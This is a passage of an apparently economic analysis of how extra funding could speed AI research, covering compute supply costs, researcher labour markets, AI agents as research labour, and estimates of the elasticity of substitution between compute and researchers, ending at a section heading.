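$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi a_Q H}\left[\left(\frac{a_Q I_q H}{Q} + 1\right)^{\chi} - 1\right]$$

The fraction I_q H/Q is new compute divided by the existing stock. When it is very small, I_Q is almost equal to I_q, so there is almost no extra cost. As purchases grow, each further chip costs (1 + a_Q I_q H/Q)^(χ−1) times the ordinary price, where a_Q sets how soon prices start to rise and χ sets how steeply. The GATE paper considers values of χ above 2 because chip factories take years to build and depend on specialised equipment.

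Suppose, purely for illustration, that χ is 3, a_Q is 0.1, and the world buys twice its existing stock of compute in a year. The last chip costs 44% more than the ordinary price. A fourfold budget buys about 2.9 times as many chips, at roughly 1.4 times the average price.

The extra cost depends on purchases relative to the stock of compute, so it falls as the stock catches up. If spending stays at four times its baseline, the world's compute eventually reaches four times its baseline too. In GATE, buyers pay more the faster they try to reach that point.

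GATE also assumes the stock loses about 30% of its value a year as chips fail or become outdated. Only about 40% of a chip's contribution is left after three years, so buying chips long before researchers need them is wasteful.

GATE's equation has no waiting times, so a rich enough buyer could double the world's stock of compute tomorrow. In reality, a memory plant can't be built that fast at any price. The model therefore probably overestimates how much compute very large sums can buy within one or two years. It is more realistic over periods long enough to build factories. Because it describes the whole world, it is of little use for a single small company, which can usually buy more chips at roughly the market price.

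### Sharing chips with customers

A laboratory also needs chips to serve its customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development, including training, and about half to run its products. Research had a larger share in 2024. If OpenAI splits extra chips the same way as in 2025, only about half of the compute it buys will directly speed up its research.

Laboratories often have to commit to chips before they know how many customers they will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's capacity wasn't keeping up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. During a shortage like this, every chip a laboratory keeps for research leaves less capacity for its paying customers.

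A public programme with no customers could use all of its chips for research. OpenAI could do the same by closing its products, which would immediately double its research compute. But at its recent rate of growth, that compute would double within about six months anyway, and closing the products would end the revenue that pays for the next year's chips.

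## How fast money becomes research labour, human and automated

A laboratory can buy research labour by hiring people or by running AI agents on its chips. Hiring is slow, and when many employers want the same people, part of the extra money goes to higher pay. Starting more agents takes minutes if the laboratory already has the chips, but it is much less clear how much research the agents do.

### Why researchers are scarce

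A doctorate in machine learning takes about five years in the United States, so a student who starts in autumn 2026 will finish around 2031, about three years after OpenAI's target date. Physicists, mathematicians and software engineers can move into AI faster, perhaps within a year. But experience with very large training runs is harder to get, because only a few companies do them.

Slow training also makes the labour supply unstable. Students choose a field partly based on current salaries but enter the job market years later, when demand may have fallen. This can create a cycle of shortage and surplus, and engineering is the standard example.

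The US government had a related problem when it doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. Supporters in Congress had wanted to spread the increase over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five, and the budget then stayed roughly flat in dollar terms. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) found in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the surge and the slowdown after it caused substantial problems in the job market for biomedical researchers. They recommend smooth growth towards a target share of GDP. A government planning a longer programme shouldn't ignore that advice, though a company that only cares about reaching a goal by 2028 might.

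### How much of the money becomes higher pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared US government research spending with the wages of scientists and engineers in a large household survey, and found that the spending raised wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of researchers rises only slightly when pay rises. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about the study, gives the example of a lawyer, who can't quickly become an electrical engineer however good the salary.

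He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. On his figures, a programme that seems to have increased research by 10% really increased it by about 7 or 8%. Employers without government money also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research of their own.

How much labour a bigger payroll buys depends on how many more researchers higher pay attracts. If a 1% pay rise attracts η% more researchers, multiplying the payroll by k multiplies the staff by k^(η/(1+η)). The table shows the result of quadrupling the payroll for several illustrative values of η. The last column shows the most time the extra staff could save if staff numbers were going to double every year anyway and staff were the only input that mattered.

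| Extra researchers from a 1% pay rise | Staff | Pay per person | Maximum time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 8 months |
| 1% | 2 times | 2 times | 12 months |
| 2% | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 16 months |
| As many as the company wants | 4 times | Unchanged | 24 months |

A single laboratory is probably nearer the bottom of the table, because it can hire from its rivals. The industry as a whole is probably nearer the top for the first year or two, since hiring between companies doesn't increase the total number of researchers.

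AI companies have offered the most sought-after researchers far larger pay increases than the wage rises Goolsbee studied. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed his description. The New York Times later reported that Meta had hired a 24-year-old researcher for about $250 million over four years. That $250 million would have bought about 5,000 H100-equivalents at the unit cost of Amazon's New Carlisle data centre.

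Those offers went to few people, so they don't show how much ordinary researchers' pay has risen. A better guide is the Wall Street Journal's estimate that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

The large offers mostly moved experienced people between companies, which helps the company that hires them much more than it helps the field. The field may still gain a little, because researchers who move take knowledge with them. The offers also made it more expensive for the other company to keep its staff. After Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, OpenAI told the rest that it was revising their pay. A company that spends extra money on keeping its existing staff doesn't reach its goal any sooner than on its baseline, unless those people would otherwise have left.

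### Why headcount is a poor measure

Despite the shortage, the leading laboratories' total staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. They could grow this fast because they were small compared with the technology companies and universities they hired from. They can't keep up this rate for long, because a company with 4,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have almost a million after five years.

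Total staff includes salespeople and lawyers, so it may grow faster or slower than the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues want laboratories to count only researchers, leaving out people who build products on top of existing models, and to report the researchers' teams and seniority. Even that count would depend on the definition of "researcher", which OpenAI uses for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

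AI makes headcount even harder to interpret. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use runs almost 12 times as much inference as the median researcher, so two researchers at the same laboratory may have very different amounts of help. Automation could also lower or raise headcount. A laboratory might need fewer people to do the same work, or it might hire more because each person can now direct several agents.

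### Buying labour with chips

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a new family of models, reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Coding agents therefore used at most 1% of OpenAI's research compute at the start of the year, since their share can't exceed 100%. By July they could have been using 5% of it, or 50%. A second 100-fold increase is impossible if they started near 1%, and unlikely even if they started much lower.

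Over the same six months, OpenAI's internal use of agents grew about 22-fold, measured in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. That figure may include departments such as sales, so the two numbers may not cover the same work. If they do, each token used at least four or five times as much compute as before, perhaps because researchers had switched to larger models. OpenAI warns that neither number measures research progress on its own.

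Anthropic has roughly 30,000 agents on its internal platform. They aren't equivalent to 30,000 extra researchers, because an agent may do one ten-minute job and then sit idle, or work on something other than research.

Agents are no longer a small expense. Over 250 working days, $600 of inference a day comes to $150,000 a year, and the $7,000 a day that OpenAI's heaviest users exceed comes to $1.75 million. That is more than the average OpenAI stock award. (These are the prices outside customers pay, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.)

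Money can also speed up automated work. GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting runs four agents in parallel by default. In OpenAI's tests, it used more tokens than a single agent but got better results in less time on three benchmarks. None measures AI research, and the scores rose by only two or three percentage points, so this is weak evidence about the parallelisation penalty in research.

The same spending also buys more capable labour over time. OpenAI tests its models on tasks based on its own AI research, such as debugging research systems and improving a model's training recipe. The largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, scored 41.9% and costs a fifth as much per token as Sol.

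Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring automated research labour as

$$N = K C^{\gamma}$$

where K is inference compute, C is the capability of the model, and γ is how much better models count relative to more compute. They measure capability as e raised to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Older estimates then put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. On these estimates, that improvement was worth somewhere between 11 and 120 times as much inference compute. The range is very wide, and γ itself comes from combining two studies of different tasks and different generations of models, so it may not apply to current research agents at all.

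If automated labour is growing anywhere near this fast, though, extra money for agents saves little time. Suppose agents were the only input to research and their labour grew 22-fold every six months, as OpenAI's token use did. Quadrupling the agent budget would then put a company less than three months ahead. The extra money would save more time once this growth slowed, and it must slow if agents already use a large share of the chips.

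### How much research the agents do

Estimates of the speed-up from AI depend heavily on what people measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, estimated that it made them about four times as productive. In a METR survey of technical workers, estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR also estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for only part of that increase. These figures cover different periods and groups of people, but the figure for model improvement, which is the closest to finished research, is much lower than the one for code.

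Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The best evidence that people misjudge their own speed is a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers were allowed to use AI on only some tasks. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools are much better now, so the slowdown probably no longer applies to most work, but the trial is still a reason to distrust surveys.

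People may also overestimate the time saved for other reasons. They may give agents work that they would otherwise have skipped because it wasn't worth doing, and then count all the hours it would have taken as time saved. They may also think mainly of the tasks that AI speeds up. If agents do half of someone's job ten times faster and leave the other half unchanged, the whole job goes less than twice as fast.

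Other errors lead researchers to underestimate how much AI speeds up their work. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may forget to count a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer consider it part of their job. They may also get used to the tools and raise their standard for a significant speed-up.

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold estimate to check whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more people or chips. On their rough calibration, each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. A fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate. So spending on better research agents probably hasn't yet started a process in which each improvement speeds up the next. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be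 rising and can't rule out that it will soon pass 15%.

Agents seem to do best when the problem is clear and the result is easy to check. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several improvements to the efficiency of its own inference. On optimisation problems, models now generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. Agents have also replaced some human technical support at OpenAI. One team used to hold regular sessions to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, but stopped because attendance fell. Sol scored 68.3% on OpenAI's own test of research debugging, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5. It still failed a substantial part of the test, so people probably still handle the harder faults.

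Agents still need supervision on longer tasks. OpenAI's agents generally became more successful at several levels of difficulty from January to July 2026, but more than half of their successes on four- to eight-hour tasks involved human help. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish a one-line correction from an hour of work. They also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably common in open-ended research.

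Choosing what to work on is harder to test. In an Anthropic comparison from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. That is progress, but picking the better of two next steps is easier than running a whole project.

An AI laboratory that buys more agents today is mostly buying engineering labour. Researchers at OpenAI, for example, mostly give their agents engineering tasks. In January 2026, the largest category of agent work there was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were writing more of that code and doing much more technical support and monitoring of runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny share of their work.

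### What happens to the staff budget

A laboratory's chips now supply labour as well as serving as equipment, so salaries are no longer its only labour cost. The laboratory can move chips between agents and experiments within days, whereas hiring a good researcher takes months. But a chip running an agent is unavailable for experiments, so a chip shortage now also limits how much labour the laboratory has. Economists disagree about whether more labour can make up for fewer experiments.

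Salaries still pay for the work that agents do badly, especially choosing research directions and judging results. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable as long as full automation depends on some steps that only people can do. If so, competition for the best researchers could increase as agents improve, and more of any increase in the staff budget would go to raising pay rather than hiring more people.

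Chips also help companies hire researchers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2025 that the researchers he was recruiting wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible.

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring research effort by adding up the growth of people, experimental compute and inference compute, each weighted by its share of research spending. This works if a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, because the last dollar spent on each input should then add about the same amount of research. Suppose people and experimental compute each triple in a year while inference compute for agents grows 100-fold. Total research effort then grows about 3.6-fold if agents average 5% of spending over the year, or sixfold if they average 20%.

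No laboratory publishes how it splits its compute between experiments and automated research labour, so a funder who gives a laboratory money "for compute" can't tell from outside which of the two it has mostly paid for.

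## Whether researchers can replace compute: models and estimates

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute measures how easily one can replace the other. What a laboratory gains from a large increase in one while the other lags behind depends on this elasticity. It matters little when both grow by the same factor, but they rarely do. Training researchers and building chip factories both take years, while OpenAI's use of AI agents grew about 22-fold in six months. Nobody has measured the elasticity convincingly for AI research, and the main attempt produced two opposite answers.

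### The production function

Most of the debate uses a formula that economists call the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

K is experimental compute and L is research labour, both in multiples of their present levels. Y is the research effort they produce together, and α is the weight of compute at the present balance. σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one sets a ceiling on research effort. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, $K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, which has no ceiling.

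Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2 as its main example. With these values, ten times the labour and the same compute give about 2.8 times the research effort, because 10^(−0.2) is about 0.63, the average of 0.63 and 1 is 0.815, and 0.815^(−5) is about 2.8. Ten times the compute alone also gives about 2.8 times the research effort, and ten times both gives 10 times. With unlimited labour and the same compute, the labour term falls to zero, which limits research effort to 0.5^(−5), or 32 times its starting level.

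The table shows what happens at other values when only one input grows.

| σ | ρ | 4 times one input | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |

For a fourfold increase, σ matters less than one might expect from the size of the debate. If people and chips would both grow 2.5-fold a year anyway, quadrupling both puts a laboratory at most 18 months ahead. Quadrupling only one puts it at most about 6 months ahead at σ = 0.5 and 11 months ahead at σ = 2.58. (At σ = 0, where each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, it saves no time at all.)

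σ matters much more if AI agents multiply research labour a thousandfold. Research effort then rises about tenfold at σ = 0.83 but 32-fold at σ = 1. It also determines what the laboratory should buy next. At the present balance, 1% more compute adds 0.5% to research effort. After a thousandfold increase in labour, 1% more compute adds 0.8% at σ = 0.83 but only about 0.01% at σ = 2.58. Compute would be the binding constraint in the first case, whereas in the second the laboratory would have little reason to buy more chips for experiments.

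The ceiling of 32 also depends on two other assumptions. If α, the weight on compute, is two thirds instead of a half, the ceiling falls to about 8. Forethought also treats Y as the pace of progress itself, which in the Jones model means there is no parallelisation penalty. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, unlimited labour speeds up progress by a factor of less than six.

### An estimate from four laboratories

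In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ for AI companies. They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Outsiders can't see how a laboratory's progress responds to each input, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what the companies bought. They assumed that each company gets its research effort as cheaply as it can. In that case

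$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where w is the cost of a researcher and r is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. If σ is 1, companies double the compute they use per researcher. If σ is 2.58, they use six times as much, because compute can do much of what the extra people would have done. If σ is 0, they don't change the ratio at all.

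Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and companies increased compute per employee by proportionally more than the relative price fell. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution is therefore 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Their second version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its largest training runs. They write this as

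$$E = x\,\frac{K}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

where K_train is training compute and x measures how well researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would mean that more researchers add nothing unless they also get more near-frontier experiments.

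The standard errors rise to 0.66 and 0.42 when Whitfill and Wu allow for their uncertainty about the data. Even then, the first estimate stays above 1 and the second below it, so noisy data alone probably don't explain the disagreement.

### Why one assumption reverses the result

The two versions differ on whether compute for research became cheaper or more expensive. The price of a single operation fell sharply, but frontier training runs grew so fast that an experiment close to their size came to cost more, even relative to researchers' pay. For example, if the price of compute halves while the largest run grows tenfold, a frontier experiment costs five times as much.

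Companies were meanwhile spending a growing share of their research money on compute. In the first version, compute was getting cheaper, so the growing share is consistent with compute being able to replace people. In the second, compute was getting more expensive, so the growing share is consistent with companies being unable to do without it.

In the second version, a laboratory that quadruples all its compute and makes its training runs four times larger can't run any more frontier experiments than before. The larger run produces a better model, but the extra compute doesn't speed up the laboratory's research.

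Whitfill and Wu at first preferred the second version. They argued that if the first were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. They conceded that this argument isn't conclusive, because adding training compute could make the estimate worse if both versions are wrong.

The second version also calls for caution because of its data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data. In effect, the second regression measures only whether staff numbers fell, for a given amount of training compute, as researchers became more expensive relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate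 especially could be badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

The first version's estimate is also less certain than it looks. With only the data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, σ falls to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. That is a qualitative change from the main result, although they describe all their checks as qualitatively similar. The second version's estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

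Whitfill and Wu later wrote a paper with Cunningham that calls their earlier findings on σ inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still described experimental compute as a possible strong complement to research labour and left its role to future work.

### Objections from readers

Whitfill and Wu published an early version on an online forum, where readers raised several objections.

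One reader checked the compute figures against OpenAI's budget. Whitfill and Wu's method put the cost of OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, but OpenAI had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that being wrong by a constant factor wouldn't change σ, as long as the error was unrelated to relative prices. That is mathematically correct, but an error of more than thirtyfold makes it harder to believe that the factor stayed constant for a decade. They agreed that the discrepancy should make people less certain of the estimates.

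Another reader doubted that companies minimise costs as the method assumes. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its progress by 50%, while doubling its chips would speed it up by only 18%, yet Anthropic spends more on chips. Hiring may cost much more than salaries, because a fast-growing company has too few people to manage and train newcomers. Some compute also comes through deals with investors such as Amazon, perhaps not at market prices. Whitfill and Wu accepted that costs like these would bias their estimate of σ. They also accepted that σ may change over time, so AI research could speed up for a while and then slow down when σ falls below 1.

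A third objection, which Whitfill and Wu agreed with, was that the model treats all labour as identical. More researchers may be a poor substitute for compute, while faster or more capable ones might be a good one. Companies have never been able to buy much extra speed or capability, so the historical data contain little evidence about how well either substitutes for compute.

The objection that most changed Whitfill and Wu's minds was that better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laboratory finds a way to train and run models with half the compute, it can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Both inputs grow without new chips, so a low σ need not stop progress from accelerating. The objection also affected their first estimate, because they had understated how quickly compute for research was getting cheaper.

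But the argument fails if only frontier experiments count. Better algorithms also make the largest training runs more effective, so the number of experiments at that scale stays the same. A laboratory could avoid this by holding its models at one level of capability and using efficiency gains to run more experiments at that level, but it would give up some of the benefits of larger training runs.

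### Forethought and Epoch AI

In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI argued that limited compute would soon stop any acceleration that came from software alone, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that show what works. Epoch had no estimate of σ for AI research, so it used 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It concluded that an acceleration would fade before software became ten times more efficient. Forethought reconstructs the argument with ρ = −0.4, which gives a maximum pace of about six times the present one.

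Forethought thinks compute limits are probably weaker than this. It argues in part that the manufacturing estimates don't transfer. Economists usually measure σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Most estimates also cover only changes within a year or so. Over longer periods, companies find ways to use whatever they have more of, and σ comes out closer to 1. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years.

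Published estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI progress at between twice and 100 times its present pace. Forethought also argues that a ceiling below ten times the present pace is implausible, because unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, learn from smaller ones and optimise every piece of software. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. Forethought therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This argument rests on intuition, as Forethought more or less admits, and a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

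Forethought's argument about multiple routes is harder to dismiss. The formula describes a single process that needs both inputs, but there may be several routes to better AI, such as improving training data or the software for running agents. Some probably need much less experimental compute than others. Researchers with scarce compute would choose the routes that need the least, so an average σ for present research could understate how easily researchers can replace compute.

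It answers the frontier-experiment argument with historical evidence. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible frontier experiments fell. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't by the usual measures.

But frontier experiments may matter in ways that don't show up in those averages. Small models can't learn some of the skills that researchers now want to improve. Researchers could have run thousands of experiments on a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and they would probably have learned little about how to train a model to reason through long problems, because GPT-2 was too weak to reason through them at all.

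Forethought expects compute limits to have little effect early on, even with a thousandfold increase in labour. The formula is consistent with this for a tenfold increase over today's level, where the pace is 3.2 at ρ = 0 and 2.8 at ρ = −0.2. But with a thousandfold increase, the pace at ρ = −0.2 is only a third of the pace at ρ = 0, so research that takes four months at ρ = 0 could take a year at ρ = −0.2.

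Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold in less than a year, which is more cautious than its list of arguments might suggest.

### Slow corporations

A thought experiment from the same debate is meant to avoid estimating σ. It compares three imaginary companies that use the same total compute, 10 million H100-years.

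| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading laboratory | Mixed, with some of the best | Equal to the world's best 100 |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. SlowCorp reverses this change, giving its researchers only a week to work, compared with a year at NormalCorp. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in that week, despite its enormous number of chips. The argument rests on a guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's results in a tenth of its year or less. If losing so much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. The best guess is a speedup of about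 twentyfold.

SlowCorp has roughly 250 times less labour than NormalCorp. In the production function with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, dividing labour by 250 reduces research effort 33-fold, but multiplying it by 250 raises effort less than eightfold. The gain equals the loss only at ρ = 0, so anyone who assumes that the two changes have similar effects has already assumed that compute won't become a bottleneck.

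The argument's reason for assuming this is that experimental compute has grown by seven or eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while the number of researchers has grown much less. The ratio of compute to researchers has therefore changed greatly, and it would be a coincidence if extra labour became much less useful at exactly today's ratio. Researchers who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could also have argued that thinking faster would help them little, and they would have been wrong.

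One reply is that real laboratories had years to adapt to each change in their mix of researchers and compute. SlowCorp, by contrast, would have 625,000 H100s per researcher and no methods for using them, and its normal training runs would take longer than the week it has. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have developed training runs that finish in a day and software that chooses most experiments automatically. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less than a present laboratory suddenly put in SlowCorp's position. How much less is very hard to guess, so the thought experiment no longer gives a clear answer.

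This reply also affects forecasts for AutomatedCorp. A laboratory that suddenly got 200,000 AI researchers would start with methods designed for abundant chips and scarce people, so progress in the first months could be disappointing. Whether this lasted would depend on how quickly the AI researchers could change those methods.

Even if the twentyfold guess is right, it doesn't show what extra funding would achieve. AutomatedCorp has more researchers than NormalCorp, and they are also faster and better. Extra funding today mostly buys more researchers, and neither people nor current agents can work 50 times as fast as NormalCorp's researchers with the judgement of the world's best.

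### Algorithms that need scale

Compute could also limit research because the best algorithms work well only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested where past efficiency gains came from. An earlier study had estimated that language models needed 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance.

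Gundlach and colleagues first removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total for small models stayed below 100-fold.

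They then trained models of several sizes to compare the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, which was common before it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at a modest level of performance and 29 times less at a higher level. Extending these trends to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of typical notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early Transformers alone. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies the gain by 3.7, and all the improvements that don't depend on scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, and by their calculation the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it, measured in logarithms.

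Much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may have come from using a few ideas in ever larger models. In that case, a laboratory that got more researchers but no more chips would gain less than the record of algorithmic progress suggests. It might also miss good ideas, because an algorithm that excels at large scale can look ordinary in a small experiment.

This weakens Forethought's historical argument. The usual measures of algorithmic progress don't separate the effect of new ideas from the effect of larger training runs. Measured progress may therefore have stayed fast because training runs were growing, even if a shortage of frontier experiments was reducing the number of new ideas.

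The size of the effect is very uncertain. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the main result extrapolates a trend to about 100,000 times more compute than they used. An abstract for the conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total gain at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure, though the share from scale-dependent changes was also close to 90%. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic and argues that better training data probably explain much of the measured progress too. It notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent changes can't easily explain.

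Researchers can also discover a scale-dependent algorithm with little compute. The first experiments with the Transformer used around 10¹⁹ FLOP by one estimate, or a few hours on a single H100. Gundlach and colleagues saw the Transformer's advantage grow with scale in even smaller experiments, although they already knew which design had won. A laboratory with hundreds of candidates would have to measure how each one's performance changes with scale, then test the most promising at close to full scale. How far researchers can replace compute depends mainly on how small those tests can be. If small tests are usually reliable, extra researchers can do a great deal with the chips they have.

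### What growth rates imply

In November 2025, in an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They illustrated this by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort, which gives λ/β. If software efficiency triples each year, OpenAI's compute grows about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, and compute has a weight of two thirds, then

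$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

The growth rates are in natural logarithms, so 1.1 means a tripling. If AI systems did all the research and needed no compute for experiments, a ratio above 1 would let progress keep accelerating without more chips or people.

With compute fixed, only the third of research effort that comes from labour can grow. Even at σ = 1, this cuts the effective ratio to about 0.3. Epoch AI has since suggested that software efficiency may be improving around tenfold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Tenfold progress would raise the effective ratio to about 0.7, which is still below 1.

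Forethought also considers the case of σ = 1 and concludes that returns would be comfortably high enough for progress to accelerate. The disagreement therefore extends beyond σ to how much weight compute has in research and how fast software has really been improving.

### What a randomised trial would measure

Ho and Whitfill want experiments instead of more statistics on old data. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much the budget affects their progress. Others would test how well algorithms carry over from small training runs to large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data.

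Cunningham and colleagues describe a fuller version in which a laboratory randomises both labour and experimental compute across teams working on the same problem. Random budgets would avoid the usual bias in laboratory records, where the most promising projects get the most chips.

The trial would need at least four groups: one with ordinary amounts of labour and compute, one with much more labour, one with much more compute, and one with much more of both. A team given only extra labour can make disappointing progress either because it lacks compute or because its members get in each other's way. When both inputs rise together, any shortfall comes mainly from crowding, so the last group helps to measure λ. Comparing it with the other groups then gives α and σ.

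Budgets in a trial would have to differ greatly to distinguish σ = 0.83 from σ = 1. At α = 0.5, doubling one input raises research effort by 40% at σ = 0.83 and by 41% at σ = 1. No realistic trial could detect that difference, although increasing one input alone can raise research effort at most 32-fold at σ = 0.83 and without limit at σ = 1. A hundredfold increase in one input would raise research effort 6-fold and 10-fold respectively, a difference that is much easier to detect.

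This is also a problem for the cheapest alternative that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, a survey asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. The answers could show which input managers think is scarcer now, but not what would happen after a thousandfold increase in AI labour, because nobody's judgement is accurate to the 1% that this would require.

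A laboratory could not increase its human staff a hundredfold, so a trial would probably have to use AI agents, which Cunningham and colleagues propose as a cheaper substitute for people. The laboratory could extend Trammell's proposed experiment by varying the compute for the agents' experiments as well as the number of agents. This would measure σ for the fastest-growing kind of labour, but not for human researchers, whose judgement might make more experiments unnecessary.

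A trial lasting a few weeks would also measure only how well agents cope with an unfamiliar mix of inputs, before anyone has developed methods that suit it. If the teams worked on small models, a high σ would show that labour can replace compute in small experiments, but not whether it can in the large experiments done at the frontier. Only the few companies with enough chips for frontier training runs could test that directly, and they would have to divert those chips from their own research.

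## What researchers and laboratory budgets say is scarce

Without a randomised trial, most evidence about which input is scarce comes from asking researchers or reading company accounts. Researchers' answers depend heavily on how much compute they already use. Accounts are hard to interpret because a company may spend a lot on something plentiful and little on something it can't get.

### A survey from before ChatGPT

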